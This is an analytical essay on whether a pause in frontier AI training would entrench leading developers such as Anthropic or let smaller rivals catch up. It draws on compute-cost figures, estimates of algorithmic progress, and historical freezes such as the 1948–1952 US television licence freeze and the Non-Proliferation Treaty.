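In normal times a technical lead fades quickly. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, gives leads on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) a half-life of six to twelve months. Taken literally, that would leave at most an eighth of a lead after three years. The note says switching costs, meaning the trouble and expense of changing suppliers, don't fade this way. During a freeze, followers can't release better models, but customers keep connecting the leaders' models to their own software and training staff to use them. When development resumes, a newcomer's model has to be good enough to justify undoing that work.

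A pause now would come while many businesses are choosing a supplier. The number of organisations paying Anthropic $100,000 or more a year rose from under 1,000 to almost 12,000 within twelve months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times its revenue in the same period of 2025.

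These customers aren't firmly committed, however. About 80% of that revenue came from usage-based sales, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that many of the largest clients have no long-term contract and could leave. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* claims that business users all complain of high switching costs, but this is an impression, not a measurement. During a pause, a dissatisfied customer could still move from Anthropic to OpenAI or Google, but not to a newcomer with a better model. A pause therefore protects the leaders as a group more than it protects any one of them.

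Customers also supply data about what works and what doesn't. Howard described how this data leads to better products, which attract more users and produce more data. A training ban would weaken this loop, because a leading company couldn't use the data to train a new frontier model. The company could still use some of the data for whatever smaller updates the rules allowed and save the rest for when frontier training resumed.

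Distribution may matter even more, and older technology companies have the advantage there. Corrigan (2025), in *AI Monopolies Are Coming. Now's the Time to Stop Them*, argues that they control many of the channels through which start-ups reach users, including phones, web browsers, online marketplaces and office software. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic, resell its Claude models and compete with it. They would make money during a pause even if another company had the best model.

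### The savings from not racing

A pause could also raise the leaders' profits by sparing them the cost of training. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?*, an article in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, reported that only 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving revenue-generating use. It suggested that slower development could make the company more efficient and let it focus on earning money from its existing models.

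The prospectus supports the 27%, but not all of the other 73% went to training. The breakdown in the table comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* and includes some estimates.

| Use of compute, January to June 2026 | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | At most 27% |
| Free access to Claude (estimate) | At most $0.64 billion | At most 7% |
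| Training, research and internal use (estimate) | At least $5.93 billion | At least 66% |
| Total | $8.95 billion | 100% |

Internal use includes Anthropic's staff running Claude for their own work, which could continue during a pause. The published figures don't separate internal use from training, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $5.93 billion a moratorium would have saved, though the amount could be large. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in those six months. With the same revenue and half the spending on training, research and internal use, it would have made an operating profit of about $2.3 billion.

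A company that cuts this spending alone risks losing customers to rivals with newer models. If all the leaders stop together, none of them falls behind and each keeps the money. Members of a cartel similarly earn more by agreeing to produce less, though here the companies would be cutting back on improvement rather than output. WKAR reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement of this kind, which they say will slow improvements to the subscriptions they pay for.

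Unlike a cartel, which usually makes its product scarce, a training pause could make today's AI services more plentiful. Anthropic says customers want more than its computing capacity can supply. If it had moved a quarter of the $5.93 billion to serving paying customers, it would have brought in about $10 billion more, at the ratio of revenue to serving costs in the table's six months. Prices would probably have fallen as supply grew, so the real gain would have been smaller. But the leaders could earn more while customers paid less for each task, at least until customers began to miss the better models they would otherwise have had.

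Much of the spending is also hard to stop. Reuters reported that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was running at about $46 billion a year, while Tom's Hardware estimates that five of its largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. About $37 billion of that is for SpaceXAI, whose contract Anthropic can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027, but the other four deals would still cost about $66 billion a year. Anthropic needs much higher sales to pay for them, which may be difficult if a pause stops its product from improving.

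Investors seemed to like Anthropic's short delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI. This is weak evidence that a pause benefits leading developers. Anthropic was stopping alone, which ought to make it lose ground to competitors, and its shares had been trading for only eleven days. Nolan reports that rumours that it had found a way to use AI against encryption had also spread over the weekend.

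Followers would also save on training, but most have less revenue to cover their costs during the pause. Their investors fund them largely because they might catch up. If a law removed that chance for three years, many investors would probably stop funding them, and the companies would face Bedoya's choice between selling and closing.

### Chips and staff for the restart

The leading companies could use a pause to prepare for its end. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November. Its contracts for computing power run until 2033 with Google and 2036 with Amazon, and it expects more of Google's chips between 2028 and 2031. After a pause from 2027 to 2030, it would probably have far more computing power than when the pause began, and could start a much larger training run as soon as the rules allowed. A follower that had lost its funding would first have to find money and chips.

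Capacity is already hard to get. Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly treat Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply everything it needs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report. A smaller company would presumably have even more trouble.

Buying computing power early has risks. If it keeps getting cheaper at its past rate, a follower that waits until the end of a three-year pause gets more than twice as much computing power for its money as a leader that bought at the start. The leader also has to keep up its payments. Világgazdaság, citing a report in The Information, says OpenAI's cash outflow could reach $45 billion this year. Companies with large profits from other businesses, such as Google and Microsoft, can afford to wait much longer. A pause might therefore entrench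 them while ruining a leader that depends on AI alone.

Experienced staff would matter as much as chips. Nolan reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. They are doing useful work and would still be on the payroll when training resumed. A follower that ran out of money would lose its researchers, many of them probably to the leaders. Corrigan says large technology companies have already absorbed AI start-ups through takeovers and "acquihires", deals made mainly to get a company's staff.

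A ban on new data centres, like the one Sanders proposed in March, would limit this stockpiling, but it would make existing data centres scarcer and more valuable to their owners. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, published in Jacobin, a socialist magazine that shares many of Sanders's aims, argues that such a moratorium would probably worsen the concentration of wealth that its supporters want to stop.

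### The cost of rules, and who writes them

Much of the cost of complying with a safety rule is the same for a small company as for a large one. If a safety case, an outside audit and better protection against theft cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.04% of its revenue on them at its second-quarter rate of sales. A start-up with annual sales of $100 million would spend 20%.

The leading companies may also have less to change to comply with new rules. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei wants a law to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and to let regulators block training they consider too risky. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) explains that Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. A competitor would have to start from nothing under a system that Anthropic had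 helped to design.

Waiting for approval costs money too. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, calls a regulator of this kind "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) correctly counters that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation, but a thriving industry can still be very hard to enter. Howard objected that under licensing a newcomer needs permission to build a model as good as those the leaders already have. He also warned that companies would try to gain control of such a powerful licensing board.

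This is the danger of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules or the regulator to its own interests. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they want to regulate. Yet large AI companies often use their influence to stop rules altogether. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) catalogued how AI companies and governments bring about capture, and found that one of the most common justifications was that regulation stifles innovation. OpenAI's Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential", then lobbied against a minor safety provision 15 months later, according to AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. Companies that oppose regulation can still try to shape the rules they can't prevent.

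### Do the leaders' motives matter?

Anthropic suggested a slowdown in June, days after it had filed confidentially to go public, as Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) points out. Critics call this "doom marketing", or selling a product by stressing how dangerous it is. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, argues that tighter regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5.5, less than two weeks after Amodei's September essay, while competing with OpenAI for attention before going public. The release fits both a cynical reading and Amodei's claim that companies can't slow down much unless their rivals do.

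Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also says its strategy of raising safety standards by example works better when the company is ahead. So even if he is sincere, he has a reason to think Anthropic's lead is good for the world, and that could affect his judgement about which rules are fair.

Self-interest explains much less of the demand for a moratorium. Amodei opposes one, and the main supporters are politicians, campaigners and researchers outside the leading companies. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has called for a negotiated freeze with China on training and releasing new models, WKAR reports. Protesters want stricter limits than Anthropic does. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Nolan.

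A measure can help incumbents and still be necessary for safety. Drug licensing makes it harder for small companies to enter the market, but it also keeps dangerous medicines away from patients, whatever reasons large drug companies have for supporting it. Motives matter more when a company is the only source for a claim about danger, for example because nobody else can examine its unreleased model. Similarly, the critics Bellamy and Frosst would benefit from continued development, but they could still be right about what a freeze would do to their companies.

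### Which effects depend on the drafting?

Any training pause that leaves existing products on sale lets the leaders keep collecting revenue, customers and data. If it binds all of them, they can also spend less on racing each other. Lawmakers can limit these gains, but changing the threshold alone won't remove them. The gains grow with time, so a three-year moratorium would affect the market much more than a six-week delay.

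Whether followers may match the leaders' models depends much more on the law's wording. A law could forbid all new training above a low threshold, or it could allow followers to build up to the level of the best existing model. It could also restrict the internal use of unreleased models, chip purchases and takeovers of weakened rivals, or leave them alone. MIRI's Halt goes furthest because it would stop both the development and the deployment of frontier AI. That would deprive the leaders of most of the income they could earn from a freeze, but it would also take useful products away from everyone else.

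The cost of compliance depends mainly on how the pause ends. A complete stop with a fixed end date requires few approvals, so companies would do most of their lobbying while lawmakers were writing the law. If the pause instead ends for each company when it satisfies a regulator, companies have a reason to lobby for as long as the pause lasts. The first company approved also gains an advantage.

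## Could a pause let followers catch up instead?

A pause stops the leaders too, and that could help the companies behind them. Suppose again that a leader finishes a training run of 10²⁶ operations shortly before a law limits everyone to 10²⁵. A follower may use only a tenth of the leader's compute, but its training methods keep improving, so every year it gets more capability out of the same number of operations. The leader's old model doesn't improve, so the follower will match it if the pause lasts long enough.

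### How long catching up takes

Researchers often combine compute and methods into one number, effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the training methods use them. Let f be the follower's compute as a fraction of the leader's, and g the factor by which efficiency improves each year. If the leader's effective compute stays at 1, the follower's is f × gᵗ after t years. It reaches parity when that equals 1, which happens after

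t = ln(1/f) / ln(g)

years. At the rate that Carlsmith uses, with compute needs halving every eight months, g is about 2.83. A follower with 10% of the leader's compute then reaches parity after about 27 months, and one with 1% after about 53 months. In a three-year pause, any follower with at least 4.4% of the leader's compute would catch up.

Carlsmith meant these figures as a warning about a rogue project that keeps training while the leader pauses, but the same arithmetic applies to a small company that keeps training legally. A competition authority would therefore welcome a kind of catching up that is very close to what a safety regulator fears.

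A follower can also buy more compute as chips get cheaper, if the law allows it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), computing power per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 each year. At that rate, the follower that started at 10% would need 21 months instead of 27 on a constant budget.

Progress in methods may also slow during a pause, as Carlsmith expects. If the compute needed halved every 16 months instead of every eight, both catch-up times would double, to 53 months for the follower with 10% and almost nine years for the one with 1%.

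### How fast do methods improve?

The eight-month figure comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI. It covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That uncertainty alone means a follower with 10% of the leader's compute could need from 15 months to four years to catch up.

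More recent estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale using results from 38 benchmarks. It measured how much capability extra compute adds within families of Meta's Llama models, where each family shares a training recipe, and attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods and data. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of six a year, but estimates from the three Llama families ranged from one (no progress) to 50.

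In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gives a best guess of 10 but says it could easily change. He also concedes that one criticism of his 2024 study could be devastating. The study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and without that assumption, the estimated rate of progress might be as much as nine times slower. At that pace, even the follower with 10% would need about 20 years to catch up.

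MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. It tracks the least compute any model used to reach each level of capability. Between 2023 and 2025, that minimum fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. Its forecast for the following year is a factor of about 20.

At the low end, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that the gains from algorithmic progress depend on scale. They trained small models with older and newer methods and found that most innovations helped only a little. Two changes accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale): the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. Both help more at larger scale, so a developer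 with little compute benefits less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, summarise the result as algorithmic progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at frontier scale.

The table puts these estimates into the formula.

| Source | Yearly gain (g) | Range given for g | Parity from 10% of the compute | Parity from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
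| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 1.5 | – | 68 months | 136 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 2.5 | – | 30 months | 60 months |
| Carlsmith, from the 2024 study | 2.83 | 1.8–5.3 | 27 months | 53 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1–50 | 15 months | 31 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2–50 | 12 months | 24 months |
| MIRI | 20 | 2–200 | 9 months | 18 months |

In some ways the higher estimates suit a pause better. A follower would be trying to match a model that no longer improves, and developers have been very good at reaching a fixed level of capability with less compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell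 by a factor of 50. At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance, and better methods explained much less.

But part of that speed comes from copying. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Leaders would presumably keep selling access to their models during a pause, so followers could keep training on their outputs unless the law or the leaders' terms of service stopped them. Distillation brings a follower close to the model it copies but does little to help the follower surpass it.

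It is also unclear how much progress would continue once compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that methods have improved alongside larger training runs, and if Gundlach's team is right, much of the measured progress came from the growth in compute itself. But the team's experiments were tiny, and Epoch AI objects that the conclusions about large models extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. A threshold for single training runs would also leave a lot of research unrestricted. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute went into final training runs.

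A twofold to sixfold yearly gain during a pause seems a reasonable guess. At twofold, a follower with 10% of the compute would need 40 months to catch up, four months longer than a three-year pause. At sixfold, it would catch up with nearly two years of the pause left.

### What the rule allows

The formula assumes that followers are allowed to turn better methods into better models. A fixed compute threshold allows this and removes the leader's compute advantage, because no new model may exceed it, but it doesn't remove a lead in methods. If the leader's methods are three times as efficient as the follower's and both improve at Carlsmith's rate, the follower stays about 13 months behind. Differences of that size are common. Mertens and colleagues found that, among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. A follower can therefore match the leader's old model,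 but by then the leader may have trained a better one within the limit.

A fixed threshold is also a poor way to keep AI from becoming more dangerous. Once a run of 10²⁵ operations can match the leader's old model, everyone is free to start exceeding it. After three years at Carlsmith's rate, a run at the limit would be equivalent to 2.3 times the leader's original run, or about 22 times at a sixfold yearly gain. The frontier would have moved well past the point where the pause was meant to hold it, without anyone breaking the law.

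A ban on all frontier training and fine-tuning avoids this. Researchers could still think of better methods, but nobody would be allowed to use them to build a frontier model or improve an existing one. In the formula, g is then 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the follower never catches up. The leader's model doesn't improve either, so the gap stays as it was when the ban began.

Between these two lies a threshold that the regulator lowers as methods improve. *The Closing Window* explains that the regulator has to do this once developers can train dangerous models with less compute than the threshold allows. If it divides the threshold by r each year, a follower that always trains at the limit reaches parity after

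t = ln(1/f) / ln(g/r)

years. The table shows what happens to a threshold that starts at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the leader's last run, if methods improve by 2.83 times a year.

| Yearly cut in the threshold | Threshold after three years | Time until a permitted run matches the leader's old model | Largest permitted run after three years (leader's old run = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | 27 months | 2.3 |
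| Divided by 1.5 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 44 months | 0.67 |
| Divided by 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 80 months | 0.28 |
| Divided by 2.83 | 4.4 × 10²³ | Never | 0.10 |

A higher r improves safety but weakens competition. If r equals g, the regulator cancels out every improvement in methods, so new models get no more dangerous and no follower ever catches up. If the regulator chooses a lower r, followers have a chance to catch up, but only because new models can become more capable and therefore more dangerous.

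Full cuts would also affect developers far from the frontier. After three years, about 140 chips, instead of 3,000, could reach the limit in three months, so inspectors would have to watch universities and quite small companies. After ten years, a single chip could reach it in nine days. *The Closing Window* suggests that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research. These would lower g, so the regulator would not have to cut the limit as much, but they would also slow the followers. A ban on publishing methods would probably hurt followers most, since they have fewer researchers and rely more on what others publish.

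The conflict is less severe if the threshold starts at the level of the leaders' own models. Suppose it starts at 10²⁶ operations and falls by a factor of 2.83 each year. A follower with only enough compute for 10²⁵ operations can use all of it for the first 27 months, and by the time the threshold has fallen to 10²⁵, its models match the leader's old one. It catches up without anyone going beyond the pre-pause frontier. The safety risk is that more developers would have models at that frontier, and each of them could lose control of one or let someone steal it.

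This only works if the regulator estimates g correctly, and published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. If the regulator divides the threshold by 2.83 each year but methods improve sixfold, the largest permitted run after three years has about 9.5 times the effective compute of the pre-pause frontier. If it divides the threshold by six but methods improve only 2.83-fold, the follower that started at 10% of the leader's effective compute never gets beyond 38%. A cautious regulator would choose the larger cut, which would hold the follower back.

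### How long do leads last now?

Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025, from several developers, scored within about 0.2 points of each other on their scale, while the frontier rose by 0.55 points a year. That puts the tenth-best model about four months behind the best. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models also lag by about four months.

If a pause holds a follower's compute constant, a follower four months behind would need more than four months to catch up, because it could close the gap only with better methods. At present it also gains from more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Multiplying that by Carlsmith's rate for methods gives growth in effective compute at the frontier of about 14-fold a year. With better methods alone, each month of lag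 would take about two and a half months to make up. A follower four months behind would need about ten months, and one six months behind, like the institute in the NPR report, about 15. Both would catch up well within a three-year pause with a fixed threshold.

Many customers don't need the best model. In a Bloomberg Opinion column written before Anthropic went public, Parmy Olson cites a September survey of 200 companies by Enterprise Technology Research. Open-weight models accounted for more than a third of the tokens these companies used, up from 23% a year earlier, and the companies expected that share to reach 41% within another year. Microsoft and Meta, both large Anthropic customers, have shifted some of their internal use from Claude to their own systems to save money.

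The change looks even larger on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. The open-weight share of tokens there rose from 7% at the end of 2025 to more than 71% in September 2026, according to the investment newsletter Banyan Hill. But open-weight models received only about 23% of the estimated spending. A token from a closed model therefore cost about eight times as much on average, and developers still paid that price for difficult work such as complex coding. These figures cover only one platform, and its users may not be typical of businesses.

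The figures suggest that a pause in which followers can advance would threaten most of the leaders' income, which comes from work that cheaper models can't yet do well. As followers caught up with the leaders' old models, they could take on more of that work, and the leaders could no longer respond with a much better model. Customers might stay for a while because switching is a nuisance, but an eightfold price difference is a strong reason to switch.

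Leaders would also have to keep paying for computing capacity. According to Olson, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to spend $1.3 trillion on data centres, chips and computing power through 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. If a pause held revenue at that level, the four large computing deals that the company can't end at short notice would eventually take nearly all of it. Anthropic could perhaps rent out some of the capacity, though probably at a lower price if other developers were also training less.

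An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that these commitments give Anthropic a powerful incentive to resist any pause, even one its own safety researchers recommend. Such an incentive fits poorly with the theory that leading companies would secretly welcome a moratorium, and better with Amodei's rejection of one. Olson thinks Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon are much better placed than the AI specialists to survive a downturn, so a pause could weaken today's leading AI companies without making the industry less concentrated.

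### What would happen without a pause?

The market may be concentrating even without a pause. If each year training compute keeps growing fivefold and chips get 1.3 times cheaper, the cost of the largest training run nearly quadruples annually and rises more than fifty-fold in three years. Few companies could afford that. Mertens and colleagues conclude that developers without access to rapidly growing compute will probably fall behind at the frontier, whatever they know about training methods.

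Without a pause, a follower with a flat budget could quickly fall further behind. Suppose it starts with 10% of the leader's compute and gains only from cheaper chips. After three years, it would have about 0.2% of the leader's compute. Its models would match today's frontier after 21 months, the same time as under a pause that let it grow, but the frontier would have advanced by then.

How much this matters depends on what one measures. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) builds on a model in which all developers share the gains from better methods and hardware, but only those at the frontier keep increasing their spending on compute. A language model's prediction error falls as effective compute grows, though with diminishing returns. If E is the effective compute of each developer, and A and α are constants, the gap in error is

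gap = A × E(follower)^(−α) − A × E(leader)^(−α)

Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap eventually closes even though the leader's advantage in compute grows without limit, but this may take a long time. With the growth rates used above and α set at 0.1 for illustration, the gap between two developers that start level would widen for about five years before it began to narrow. A small difference in prediction error could matter a lot for some tasks and hardly at all for others, so a smaller gap in error doesn't guarantee a smaller gap in sales.

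AI-assisted research could concentrate the market faster. If the best models speed up the search for better methods, and only their developers can use them freely, g is higher for the leaders than for everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, for this loop to sustain itself without more people or chips, each additional point on Epoch AI's index of model capability would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They put the actual figure since coding agents appeared at about 9%. They think the effect is getting stronger and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also point to a slower loop that already exists, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute.

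Some evidence also points against concentration. Leads were still short in late 2025, after years of rapidly growing budgets, and open-weight models have gained customers during the most expensive phase of the race so far. But during that time followers could raise money and learn from a steady stream of new models. Nobody has observed how followers fare when frontier development stops, so the case for catching up during a pause and the case for entrenchment both rest on extrapolation.

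A pause could help some followers and hurt others. A follower that is six months behind and can raise money as fast as the leaders would reach today's frontier in six months without a pause. Under a fixed threshold that held its compute constant, it would need about 15 months, so it has good reason to object. A follower with a flat budget would gain from the same threshold, because the leaders would stop outspending it. Under a full ban, or a threshold that starts low and falls as fast as methods improve, neither follower could catch up before the pause ended.

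## What did earlier freezes and licensing rules do to competition?

Nobody has stopped frontier AI development, but governments have frozen entry to other fields, and scientists once halted some of their own experiments. These episodes give some idea of what happens to the leaders and to those behind them. None closely matches an AI moratorium, but the most similar is a freeze on American television licences.

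### Television, 1948 to 1952

On 30 September 1948 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, stopped processing applications for new television stations. Existing stations were interfering with one another, and the 12 very-high-frequency (VHF) channels in use were too few for a growing industry. The order held up 420 proposed stations, according to TV Technology's *Fifty Years Of UHF TV*. The FCC expected to need six to nine months (Boddy 1993, *Fifties Television*), but disputes over colour television and the new channel plan stretched the freeze to three and a half years.

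Stations already on the air, or with a permit to build, could carry on. Their number rose from 50 to 108 during the freeze, and the number of television sets from 1.2 million to 15 million, so Boddy finds the word "freeze" misleading. All this growth went to companies that already had licences or permits when the freeze began. Of the 63 local markets with television, 40 had a single station and only three had four or more.

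The shortage of stations hurt the smaller networks most. NBC, CBS, ABC and DuMont could sell national advertising only if local stations carried their programmes. A station with no local competitor could choose from all four, and many station owners also ran radio stations tied to NBC or CBS. Long, in *Television Network Development*, puts the advertising billings of NBC and CBS at two to four times those of ABC or DuMont. He also says the two leaders faced competition from the other networks in only 12 markets, but that was a claim DuMont made to the FCC, and DuMont was not neutral.

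The smaller networks also paid high prices for the cables between cities, on which AT&T had a monopoly. Eight hours a day cost $39.50 per mile each month. Two hours a day at the rate for occasional users came to $69, so a small network saved nothing by using the cables less. DuMont complained to the FCC, which did nothing. DuMont closed its network in 1955.

The freeze clearly kept new stations out, but it is harder to say how much it contributed to DuMont's failure. Mutual and Philco had dropped their plans for networks earlier in 1948 because they lacked money. DuMont was short of capital too, and had no radio network to support it in years when every television network lost money. It was also behind from the start, with 14 affiliated stations at the end of 1948, compared with 28 for CBS and 24 for NBC.

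Boddy mainly blames the channel plan that ended the freeze. The plan nominally allowed 2,053 stations, according to Time's *TV Thaw*. But most of the new channels were in the ultra-high-frequency (UHF) band, which few sets could receive, and the FCC usually put them in cities that also had VHF stations. Viewers had little reason to buy UHF sets, and without viewers the stations couldn't attract advertisers. By 1956, 56 UHF stations had gone bankrupt and another 151 with permits had never gone on the air, while only four of 276 new VHF stations had closed. Only seven cities had the four VHF channels that four competing networks needed.

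The freeze probably made a better plan harder to adopt. In 1949 DuMont proposed moving 20 working VHF stations to UHF, so that stations in the same city would compete on equal terms. By 1952 Americans owned over 17 million sets that received only VHF. Long thinks the FCC was unwilling to harm existing stations. But in July 1949, less than a year into the freeze, the FCC had already proposed much the same plan it later adopted, so the delay can't be the whole explanation.

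It is also unclear whether the leaders wanted the delay. Allen DuMont accused CBS of using the colour question to prolong the freeze. Yet in May 1951 CBS asked for more VHF stations in important markets and for a policy that would make television as competitive as possible, according to Broadcasting Telecasting (1952). Existing stations did gain from some decisions. When the FCC let them temporarily increase their power in 1951, while applicants were still waiting, Commissioner Robert Jones objected in a dissent printed in Television Digest (1951) that "the first to benefit are the existing stations".

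*Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow 2006) used the freeze as a natural experiment to study how television affected voting. It compared places that got television early with places that got it late, partly because of the freeze. The same method doesn't work for studying the freeze's effect on the networks, because all four competed in one national market under one freeze.

### Doctor-owned hospitals since 2010

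The Affordable Care Act of 2010 stopped new hospitals owned wholly or partly by doctors from billing Medicare for patients those doctors refer. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, provides about half the revenue of many hospitals, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obamacare wounds doctor-owned hospitals*, so in practice the law is close to a ban. Existing doctor-owned hospitals could still bill Medicare but now needed special permission to expand. General hospitals, their main competitors, faced no such limit.

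New physician-owned hospitals almost stopped entering the market under the Affordable Care Act, according to a *Health Affairs* study described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Study finds ACA blocked formation of physician-owned hospitals*. The industry's trade group says its members abandoned 37 planned hospitals and 20 major expansions, Healthcare Dive reports, though some of those might have failed anyway. Existing hospitals can apply for permission to expand, but only eight have formally applied in 16 years, according to the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank that opposes the restrictions.

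Competitors had lobbied for restrictions long before 2010. In December 2003 Congress barred new doctor-owned specialty hospitals from billing Medicare for 18 months. *For-Profit Hospitals Have Thrived Because of Generous Public Reimbursement Schemes* describes how other hospital groups lobbied hard to extend the moratorium. Congress reimposed it in 2005 and lifted it in 2006, but the wider restriction became permanent in 2010. Germany's temporary nuclear moratorium was also followed by a permanent rule after it ended.

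There is a serious case for restricting doctor-owned hospitals. Doctors who own a hospital have a financial reason to send patients there, and critics say these doctors pick the healthiest patients. ASHE's *Introduction of POHs Could Lead to Reduced Overall and Medicare Margins* argues that new doctor-owned hospitals could weaken rural hospitals financially. ASHE belongs to the American Hospital Association, whose members would face the new competition, but rural hospitals often do have thin margins.

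There is strong evidence that the law blocked entry, since it removed new doctor-owned hospitals' largest source of income, but much weaker evidence that it increased concentration. *Reconsidering the Ban on Physician-Owned Hospitals to Combat Consolidation* (Mandelberg, Smith and colleagues, 2024) argues that doctor-owned hospitals had been a rare check on consolidation. But hospitals were merging for other reasons too, and doctors owned only a few hundred of the country's roughly 6,000 hospitals. It is uncertain how much the law changed prices or market shares.

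Like this law, an AI moratorium that spared existing models would protect what already exists. But general hospitals could still expand and buy better equipment, whereas a training ban would also stop the leading AI companies from improving their main product.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, used a cut-off date to determine which countries counted as nuclear-weapon states. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the official text from the UN's disarmament office, defines them as those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, China having first tested a bomb little more than two years before the cut-off. Article I forbids these five to give nuclear weapons to anyone, and Article II forbids all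 other members to acquire them.

The other members received two promises in return. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to sharing equipment and knowledge for it. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline or penalty. The global stockpile rose from under 40,000 warheads in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986, then fell to around 12,000. All five states still have nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia own nearly nine-tenths of the total.

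India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed, and most experts believe that Israel has them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty therefore preserved the legal status of the original five nuclear powers but did not completely prevent other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

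In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty seems to have succeeded, since only four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons in more than half a century. American and Soviet security guarantees, the cost of a weapons programme and diplomatic pressure also held the number down, so we can't know how much the treaty contributed.

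The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was partly meant to entrench the existing nuclear powers, because each new one adds to the danger. An AI moratorium that limits how many developers reach the frontier faces the same conflict between safety and competition. The treaty's Article IV bargain, which protects other members' right to peaceful nuclear technology, would be harder to apply to AI. Inspectors can distinguish reactor fuel from weapons material by how far a country has enriched it, but the same AI model can help a company write software and help an attacker break into it. A model is also much easier to steal or copy than a stockpile of enriched uranium.

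### Europe's data protection law

Since 25 May 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required companies that handle EU residents' personal data, including Google and Facebook, to limit and protect what they collect. Fines can reach 4% of global revenue. Unlike the other cases, the GDPR didn't exempt incumbents or freeze entry.

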